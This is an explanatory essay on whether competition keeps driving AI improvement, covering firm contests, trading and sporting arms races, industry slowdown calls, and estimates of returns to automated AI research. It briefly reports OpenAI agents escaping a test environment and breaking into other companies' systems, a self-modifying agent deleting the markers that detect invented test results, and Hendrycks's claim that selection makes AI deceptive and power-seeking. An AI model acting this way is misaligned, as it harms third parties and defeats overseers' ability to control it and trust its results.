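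Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply. The growth in near-daily use may not reflect demand for better models, since it could consist largely of people asking simple questions more often. OpenAI's spending is stronger evidence of such demand, because its staff can use some of the best models in the world and still find more work for them, although a company that sells coding agents also has other reasons to use them heavily.

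Azhar expects cheap models to lead people to better ones. He says they create "new users, new habits, new expectations", and that some of those habits eventually require abilities only the leading models have. The step formula gives one reason why this could happen. A person who asks a model one question at a time may be happy with 99 per cent accuracy. Once the model is cheap and familiar enough, the same person may trust it with a job of 500 steps in which any error is fatal. It will succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, while a model with 99.9 per cent accuracy will succeed about 61 per cent of the time.

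Researchers could test Azhar's prediction by following the same customers for several years. If he is right, those who start with cheap models for simple work should later pay for better ones to do harder work, even as the cheap models improve. If Raffel and Black are right, most customers should keep using models of the same ability and pay less for them over time. Companies that send each request to the cheapest model able to handle it already have much of the data needed, since their records show how the share of requests that need an expensive model changes over time.

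## How competition keeps selection going, and how rules halt it

A lawyer who uses a language model to draft a standard lease can reach a point where a better model would make no difference. In trial preparation that point may never come, because the other side has a model too and the better-prepared side has the advantage. Chess players, armies and racehorse owners also have no fixed sufficiency threshold, since how well they must perform to win depends on how good their rivals are.

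### A contest between two firms

Suppose two firms share a market worth $100 million a year in profit. Each year, each firm decides whether to spend $20 million on improving its product. If both spend, or neither does, their products are equally good and they split the market evenly. If only one spends, it takes $80 million that year and the other takes $20 million. A lead lasts one year. These are the profits in millions of dollars, after the cost of the improvement:

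| | Firm B stops | Firm B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A stops | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 60 |
| Firm A continues | A 60, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

If B stops, A earns 60 by continuing and 50 by stopping. If B continues, A earns 30 by continuing and 20 by stopping. A does better by continuing in either case, and the same is true of B. So both continue and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

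These figures do not depend on how good the products already are, so after a year in which both firms spend, they are level again and face the same choice. Rising costs can end the contest, because a lead is worth only $30 million to either firm. If the first improvement costs $20 million and each one after it costs 20 per cent more than the last, the third costs $28.8 million and the fourth $34.6 million, so the firms will stop after three.

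Firms that compete every year might also agree to stop. A firm that broke the agreement would gain $10 million in the first year, then lose $20 million in every later year if its rival never trusted it again. Cheating would pay only if the firm valued next year's money at less than a third of this year's. But if the rival took ten years to work out why it was losing sales, the firm would gain $10 million in each of those years, and cheating would pay if it valued next year's money at less than about 90 per cent of this year's. An agreement to stop is much more stable when each side can see what the other is doing.

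Competing costs the two firms a combined $40 million a year. If buyers gain more than that from the better products, the public benefits from the competition, as buyers of disk drives did. If the product is useful only for beating someone else, the money is wasted.

### Trading in milliseconds

The best measurements of such a race come from finance. Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade in New York, both of which follow the same index of 500 large American companies. Their prices move together almost perfectly over an hour but hardly at all over a millisecond, because news of a price change takes time to travel. During that delay, a fast trader can buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one at almost no risk.

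The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit per opportunity stayed near 0.08 index points for each unit traded. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility and averaged about 800 a day. In total, they were worth about $75 million a year for this one pair of investments.

The traders became 14 times as fast but earned no more as a group. Their profits didn't dwindle either, as they should have if the traders had been using up a fixed stock of pricing errors. Every price change creates a new gap, and somebody always collects the money, so the extra speed only determined which traders got paid.

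Traders spent heavily on faster connections. In 2010 a company called Spread Networks finished a $300 million cable that cut the round trip for data between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave towers soon made the cable obsolete by bringing the time below 9 milliseconds, because signals travel faster through air than through glass. The speed of light sets a minimum of about 8 milliseconds, but traders still compete near that limit because one can win by a millionth of a second. Some exchanges give every customer in their data centres the same length of cable, so that nobody gains by renting a closer rack.

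Ordinary investors pay part of the cost of these races. A firm that posts buying and selling prices risks losing money to a faster trader before it can update them, so it offers everyone slightly worse prices. In a later study of the London Stock Exchange, Budish and two other economists estimated that eliminating the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent.

Cramton and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with an auction every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrived in that time and fill them together at a single price. A trader who was a tenth of a millisecond faster than the others would benefit only from news that arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, or one time in a thousand. When several traders noticed the same pricing error, they would have to outbid one another, so most of the profit would go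 to the person on the other side of the trade. Fast equipment would hardly be profitable, so nobody would have to ban it.

Exchanges have been slow to adopt the idea, partly because they sell fast connections and data to the traders. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which removes some of the advantage of speed. But Taiwan's stock exchange replaced its periodic auctions with continuous trading in 2020.

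### Limits in sport and at sea

Sporting bodies often set a stopping point directly. In 2008 Speedo introduced a racing swimsuit with polyurethane panels that compressed the body and reduced drag. By 2009 other makers were selling suits made entirely of polyurethane, which also helped swimmers float higher. Swimmers set 43 world records at that year's world championships in Rome. The sport's governing body, then called FINA, voted 168 to 6 to ban these suits, and from January 2010 allowed only textile suits that left the arms and lower legs bare.

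Nobody broke another world record in a 50-metre pool until July 2011. César Cielo's 2009 record of 46.91 seconds in the men's 100 metres freestyle stood until 2022, and Paul Biedermann's 2009 record in the 200 metres still stood in 2025.

The ban was easy to enforce. Officials can see what a swimmer is wearing, manufacturers have to submit their suits for approval, and a swimmer who refuses the rules can't win an Olympic medal anywhere else. Most swimmers also had nothing to lose from the ban, since each had needed the new suit only because the others wore it.

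Manufacturers and swimmers turned to improving what FINA still allowed. Manufacturers wove carbon fibre into textile suits to compress the body, and swimmers worked on their starts and their underwater kicking, which another rule limits to 15 metres after each start and turn. In 2024 Pan Zhanle swam the 100 metres in 46.40 seconds, half a second faster than Cielo had in a polyurethane suit.

Cycling gives a better idea of how much a rule can limit performance. In 1996 Chris Boardman rode 56.375 kilometres in an hour on an advanced bicycle, with his arms stretched out in front of him. The sport's governing body then restricted the hour record to bicycles like the one Eddy Merckx had used in 1972. In 2000 Boardman rode one of these for 49.441 kilometres, which was 12 per cent less than in 1996 and 10 metres more than Merckx. He was four years older, but most of the difference was probably due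 to the bicycle and riding position. While the rule was in force, cyclists still wanted to go faster and engineers still knew how to help them. The governing body relaxed the rule in 2014, and Filippo Ganna rode 56.792 kilometres in 2022.

States have no governing body above them, but they have sometimes agreed on limits. In 1922 five naval powers, including Britain, the United States and Japan, capped the size of battleships and largely stopped building them for ten years. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign observers could watch, so large-scale cheating would have been hard to hide. The navies competed by building cruisers instead, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, the limits expired two years later, and the battleship race resumed.

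### Who directs selection in AI?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between states will determine which AI systems spread. He thinks AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. He expects people to hand more decisions to whichever systems help them beat their rivals, and he expects those systems to become deceptive and seek power.

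In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek because breeders got rid of aggressive animals. Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI meets that standard because people decide which models to train, copy and release. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, while breeders get the traits they want. Human control doesn't guarantee safety, since some breeders want fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. But Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines became safer while competing fiercely, because passengers cared about safety and regulators insisted on it.

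Their argument about docility is much less convincing when applied to stopping selection. Breeders control which animals reproduce, so they could stop selecting as a group, but a breeder who stopped alone would lose customers. If a poultry company decided that its hens were good enough, farmers would buy chicks from a competitor whose hens laid more. The broiler and dairy breeders who ran into trouble changed what they selected for and kept selecting. Selection did stop for decades in a few populations, such as the 1957 broilers and the Minnesota cows, but their owners kept them for comparison and did not have to sell them to farmers.

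Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can produce results nobody intended. A popular version of their argument, published on Human Progress, even includes the claim that the market "constantly weeds out unsuccessful AIs and preserves the best", which is close to Hendrycks's premise. Their aviation example shows competitors improving a trait without end. Nuclear power comes closer to stopping, but because of regulation rather than competition. Some analysts they cite believe that safety rules have hampered its growth.

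Hendrycks's account better explains why selection continues, but competition alone doesn't keep every trait improving. Airlines compete hard and their aircraft have not become faster, because speed costs too much. Copying can also weaken the incentive to improve. Boudry and Friederich mention that technology companies borrow heavily from one another. In the two-firm contest, if the rival could copy an improvement within six months, a lead would be worth $15 million instead of $30 million, and neither firm would spend $20 million to get it. AI companies copy each other quickly but keep spending, presumably because having the best model for a few months is worth a lot to them.

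Boudry and Friederich argue that AI developers, like breeders, decide the direction of selection. Hendrycks's argument implies that whether any one developer can stop without falling behind depends on the others. This would change if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, which Boudry and Friederich compare to animals going feral. Even all the developers together might then be unable to stop selection.

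### Giving up one ability

Developers sometimes decline to select for a particular ability. When the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

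| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed and put it behind a rival it would otherwise have beaten. Its hacking ability still rose, and the released model kept about five-sixths of the gain over its predecessor. The ability came back largely by itself, probably because finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it.

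The company also gave up fairly little through this restraint. Most customers want a model that writes code, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. Halving its coding score would have been a much harder test of whether a company can give up an advantage.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the cybersecurity risk. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had deliberately selected for the ability to find security flaws by rewarding it during training.

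### Slowing everything

Slowing progress in general hurts a company more. OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026, after its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems. Companies can make such pauses because they are short. That same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). The statement's reason, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that "intense competitive pressure" makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

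Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the problem a prisoner's dilemma and added that American companies and policymakers fear losing their lead to China. The best Chinese model was only about three months behind, so if the American companies alone paused for much longer than that, they would lose the lead if their Chinese rivals kept up their pace.

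One answer is a conditional promise like the one quoted in a Lawfare article, in which a leading developer expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier do so "in a verifiable manner". Verification matters in the two-firm contest because a firm that cheats secretly does much better than one whose rival notices at once. But according to the July statement, the technical and political tools for slowing the whole industry do not yet exist. Rules on AI development are also harder to enforce than rules on swimsuits, because a training run is harder to inspect and a company that ignores the rules can still sell its model.

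On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Six days later, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would give subscribers less for their money.

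Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself. But a company that slows down by itself earns 20 in the two-firm contest. Antitrust law exists largely to prevent agreements like the one that earns each firm 50, because customers usually benefit from the race. It has no simple way to deal with a race that may also endanger people who aren't customers.

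Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not have to wait for one, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Even if the lawsuit fails, it may discourage companies from working together. Felstead (2025) had already warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny could deter AI companies from useful cooperation.

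There was little sign of a slowdown by the autumn. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't prove that Amodei's appeal failed, because about a third of that period came before his essay and companies can't change research plans overnight. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a second essay, in which Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit. A law would bind all the American companies at once, without their having to make an agreement among themselves.

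### Do people eventually build everything they can?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture gives a general reason to doubt that restraint can last. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide (*The Future of Humanity*, 2009). The order in which they pursue technologies would then affect when each capability arrives, but not which ones they end up with.

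Bostrom's conjecture applies only if research continues, so a civilisation that collapsed or gave up research would not be a counterexample. He allowed that the conjecture could still be false, because some capability might be too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort, or people might continue research in general but never develop one particular technology. The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than products, so it could be true even if nobody revived Concorde. If it is true and research continues, this kind of progress will eventually end because no important basic capabilities will be left to obtain.

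Bans on a single technology are the best test of whether rules can halt selection, since research elsewhere continues, and their record is mixed. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018. Many countries forbid human cloning, but there has been little reason to break these bans because few people badly want it and the technique often fails. There was more reason to break the 1972 convention against biological weapons, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running a huge programme to make them.

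In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos to start pregnancies, which was forbidden or strongly discouraged almost everywhere at the time.

Three children were born, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. He used CRISPR, a tool that thousands of laboratories were already improving for other purposes. The rules against editing embryos did not slow those improvements, so the rules became easier to break every year.

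How long a ban is likely to last depends on how the risk of somebody breaking it changes over time. If the risk stays at 2 per cent a year, the ban has a 36 per cent chance of surviving 50 years and less than a 2 per cent chance of surviving 200. If the risk starts at 2 per cent but falls by a twentieth of its value each year, because enforcement improves or people lose interest, the ban has about a two in three chance of lasting for ever. Bostrom's conjecture holds only if the risk stays high enough for long enough, and we can't tell from a few decades of bans whether it does.

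For AI, the risk would probably rise unless regulators kept tightening the rules. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, which would be a fall of about 180-fold in five years. To hold models at one level of ability, a law capping training computation would have to lower the cap by the same factor, and by the end it would apply to many more companies. If the law also slowed the research that makes training more efficient, regulators could lower the cap more gradually.

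## When the improved system does the improving

Most products of selection don't speed up the search for their successors. A racehorse passes on its genes, but its speed doesn't make its owner better at choosing its mates. AI research consists largely of writing programs, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI models can now do much of that work. A better model can therefore help its developers build the next one sooner. Chip designers have long had a milder form of this advantage, since they use computers to lay out new chips. Progress will accelerate only if the help grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

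### A formula for the feedback

The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard formula for the pace of research in 1995, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting it to data. Leaving out a constant, it is

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, such as how much a program can do with a given amount of computation, and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, the growth rate of A halves each time A doubles.

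A breeder with a fixed staff is in that position, and each doubling of A takes twice as long as the last. If AI does the research, doubling a program's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies, so R rises in proportion to A. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* makes this assumption in its simulations. When A and R both double, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^λ/2^β, so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β at 1 and λ at 0.7, that is 2^0.3, or 23 per cent longer each time. With λ at 1.2, it is 2^(−0.2), or 13 per cent shorter.

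The table shows how many years a given number of doublings would take, if β is 1 and the first doubling takes one year.

| Doublings | Fixed research effort | AI research, λ = 0.7 | AI research, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 30 | 5.8 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 273 | 7.2 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 17,700 | 7.7 |

With λ at 0.7, progress keeps slowing but has no maximum, like the power law that fits Lenski's bacteria. With λ at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. That can't happen, so something outside the formula would have to stop the acceleration, such as legislation, a physical limit or a shortage of chips. Forethought roughly estimated that software could still improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or forty doublings. That limit would hardly matter with λ at 0.7, but with λ at 1.2 progress would reach it in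 less than eight years.

Economists usually assume that λ is no higher than 1, since doubling the number of researchers shouldn't more than double their output. But acceleration requires only that λ exceed β. If λ were 0.8 and β were 0.6, each doubling would also be 13 per cent shorter than the one before.

### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good made the best-known case that self-improvement could accelerate. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He had sketched the idea earlier, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, cites his 1959 work.

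Good's argument establishes that each machine could improve on the last, but not that the improvements would come faster and faster, which an explosion requires. With λ at 0.7, each machine still improves on the last, but every improvement takes longer than the one before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI could kill everyone, tried to fill this gap in 2013. He asked what returns a mind would get on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning using its intelligence to produce larger, faster or better-designed minds. He drew part of his evidence from human evolution. Our brains are only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet we can do far more, and Yudkowsky argued that natural selection would not have kept enlarging them if the returns had been falling steeply. But our ancestors used their intelligence to hunt and to deal with one another, not to redesign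 their brains. Their history suggests that extra intelligence was useful, but it doesn't show whether λ exceeds β.

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, at an event held by the trading firm Jane Street (mentioned in Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*). Hanson argued that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements, spread among many firms that copy and trade with one another, so a single AI system improving itself in isolation would have to outdo all of them together. His argument counts against one system leaving the rest of the world behind, but much less against rapid growth in general. Hanson has suggested that AI could eventually make the world economy double in about a month.

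François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He said a mind's abilities depend heavily on its surroundings and tools, so a better brain alone wouldn't achieve much. He also said science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet its progress has stayed roughly steady while the number of scientists has grown exponentially. The falling research productivity of chip makers and seed companies supports him on that point. But the feedback in science is weak, because a new theory doesn't create more scientists. It would be stronger in AI if models were good enough to do research, since better software would then add researchers.

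### Estimates of the returns

Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. If research effort (R) rises in proportion to the level of technology (A), progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. Researchers can estimate r from past records because, when technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort.

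Erdil and colleagues measured how much less computation each version of the chess program Stockfish needed to play at the same level. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) covers computer vision and language models, and measures effort by the number of published papers. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI compares these results with his own estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The ranges in the table are 90 or 95 per cent intervals.

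| Software | Source | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| AI models at fixed tasks | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Three of the four ranges include 1, so they are consistent with both slowing and acceleration. The ranges also don't account for problems in the data. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which most language models borrow from computer vision. Stockfish improved sharply in 2020 when its developers added a kind of neural network that a programmer had invented for shogi, and a count of people working on chess programs would miss that programmer's work too. Ho and Whitfill suspect that adding academic research to their measures would raise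 r, because effort has grown more slowly in universities than in companies.

Erdil and colleagues report a more basic difficulty. They often found no measure of effort that fitted the record of progress significantly better than the assumption that effort made no difference. If a researcher chooses a measure for other reasons, that choice partly determines the result.

In Tadepalli's own model, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research that a given stock of chips produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in the "weak links" model of the economy. Improving capability alone means the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

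Tadepalli estimated the returns on capability by combining METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. By his calculation, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability, compared with 1.07 for efficiency, so he expects efficiency to be the bottleneck. The 60 per cent is doubtful, because METR chose its tasks to test models, and real research may contain many more long or poorly defined tasks. If so, the returns on capability would be lower and an explosion less likely.

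Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and 49 per cent of them led to an explosion. He warns against reading this figure as a probability. Efficiency growth mattered most. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, none led to an explosion, while in the fifth with the fastest, 85 per cent did. Existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

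### Do experiments need more chips?

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A million automated researchers could propose ideas quickly, but finding out which ideas work requires training models, which takes computing power. If chips and researchers are complements, a fixed supply of chips limits how fast software can improve, just as a fixed supply of machines would limit output in an economy with unlimited intelligence.

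Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, calculates this limit for different elasticities of substitution. It gives chips and researchers equal weight and holds the number of chips fixed.

| Elasticity | Fastest possible software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
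| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Epoch AI had argued for an elasticity of about 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing. Forethought considers this too low for AI research because manufacturing estimates come from factories where the ratio of workers to machines varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change the ratio of researchers to chips by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best instead of the median employee. Their median answer was about six times as fast.

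Better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a training method needs half the computation, they can test twice as many models of a given ability. Sceptics reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that these need more computation as the models grow. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software kept improving. This is a good reply to the claim that progress needs a fixed number of very large experiments. It is a weaker reply to the claim that they help a great deal, because the number of researchers was rising quickly over the same period, which could have offset the decline.

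Disagreement about large experiments also explains why *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* found two contradictory elasticities. It got a high one by measuring total research computing and one near zero by counting near-frontier experiments. The paper covers four companies from 2014 to 2024, but its only figure for the split between research and training computing is OpenAI's for 2024. Applying that ratio to every company and year amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so the data are too poor to favour either result.

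An elasticity of 1 removes the ceiling but doesn't guarantee an explosion. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of the input to AI research and researchers for the rest. If software progress multiplies only the researchers, each 1 per cent gain raises total research effort by about a third of 1 per cent, so r has to be divided by three. Their estimate of r for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63. With β at 1 in the formula, each doubling would take 29 per cent longer than the last.

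Forethought's note defines an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute in less than a year without more hardware, and estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of one. Forethought expects a shortage of chips to have little effect at first but to matter more after software has improved by several orders of magnitude.

### Programs that improve programs

Some AI systems already run the whole selection loop by themselves. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the system builds on the best versions. One of its discoveries cut the time needed to train Google's own language models by 1 per cent. Developers would need 69 successive reductions of that size to halve the training time.

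The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI described in the same year, changes its own code. It consists of a language model and a program that lets the model read and edit files. The system rewrites that program, tests the new version on software problems, and keeps an archive of working versions to modify further. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. But its language model never changed, so it could improve only its tools and working methods, and those gains would probably run out. One version also got a better score by deleting the markers the researchers used to detect invented test results, a case of over-optimisation.

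Language-model developers can close the larger loop because they use each model to help train the next. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that Anthropic reported its Claude models led more than 26 per cent of its AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster their research goes. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators check such numbers.

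Researchers' own impressions are not reliable either. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Models have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask staff how much AI speeds up their work.

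### Twice the pace

The best evidence so far is METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

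Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the company thought publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of progress would require much more than doubling research labour. Suppose that software and training computation each supplied half of the old rate of progress. If computation keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If researchers and experiments matter equally for software, and the supply of chips for experiments hasn't changed, the pace of software progress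 rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase ninefold. Cotra allows for other assumptions and for improvements getting harder to find, and arrives at roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

The calculation assumes that experiments didn't get more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that they probably did, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If both inputs quadruple, progress is four times as fast, while quadrupling labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast. By his estimate, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half once research computing is counted. METR was confident that growth in training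 computation didn't explain the acceleration, but training computation is separate from the computing used for experiments.

Tadepalli's point matters for the feedback loop because a company has to buy its chips. If much of the acceleration came from chips, sustaining it would require continued spending as well as better software.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has so far seen no strong diminishing returns and no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But a doubled pace doesn't establish that r is above 1. Any large increase in research effort speeds up progress for a while, even if each later doubling takes longer. Researchers need to time several doublings in a row to tell whether r is above 1. With β at 1, the fourth doubling would take 1.9 times as long as the first if λ is 0.7, but only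 two-thirds as long if λ is 1.2. Even rough measurements could detect that difference if researchers adjusted them for growth in computing power.

### Can a computer mark AI research?

Patel used to think that superintelligence was most of a decade away and now expects it by 2030, largely because of the models' progress in mathematics. He grants that they are much better at proving conjectures than at asking deep questions. A system that can only keep trying known ideas could still do more for AI research than for mathematics, because AI developers mostly want a model that scores better, whereas mathematicians want to understand new ideas.

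Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty is in defining a score worth raising. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that developers already have good measures, such as prediction error on unseen text or how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods invented for one task, such as the transformer for translation, often work on others. This answer is reasonable for the early stages of training, but less convincing for work where heavy selection raises the score without improving the result, as it did with reward models.

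Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in early training than better designs did. Ho and Whitfill had written that such a result could make an explosion less likely. Patel disagrees, because most of the gains came from filtering data and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. If he is right, AI could take over that work too. Data that require new experiments or human specialists would be harder to automate.

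### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In November 2026 Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026). Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed on a good deal, including that the risk was large enough for the world to need a serious plan.

Erdil and Kokotajlo differed most on whether software can accelerate its own improvement with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in a feedback loop that lasts for many orders of magnitude and fits perhaps ten years of progress into six months. He gave it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion above 50 per cent. He thinks AI research is slightly more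 likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, and he expects weaknesses such as the models' need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly after that.

Erdil's forecast for 2027 is still ambitious. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed. Such progress wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is compatible with either view of the feedback loop. A year without full automation wouldn't settle it either. If Kokotajlo's view gives full automation a 55 per cent chance in 2027 and Erdil's gives it 5 per cent, its absence would be about twice as likely on Erdil's view (95 against 45 per cent), while its arrival would be 11 times as likely on Kokotajlo's.
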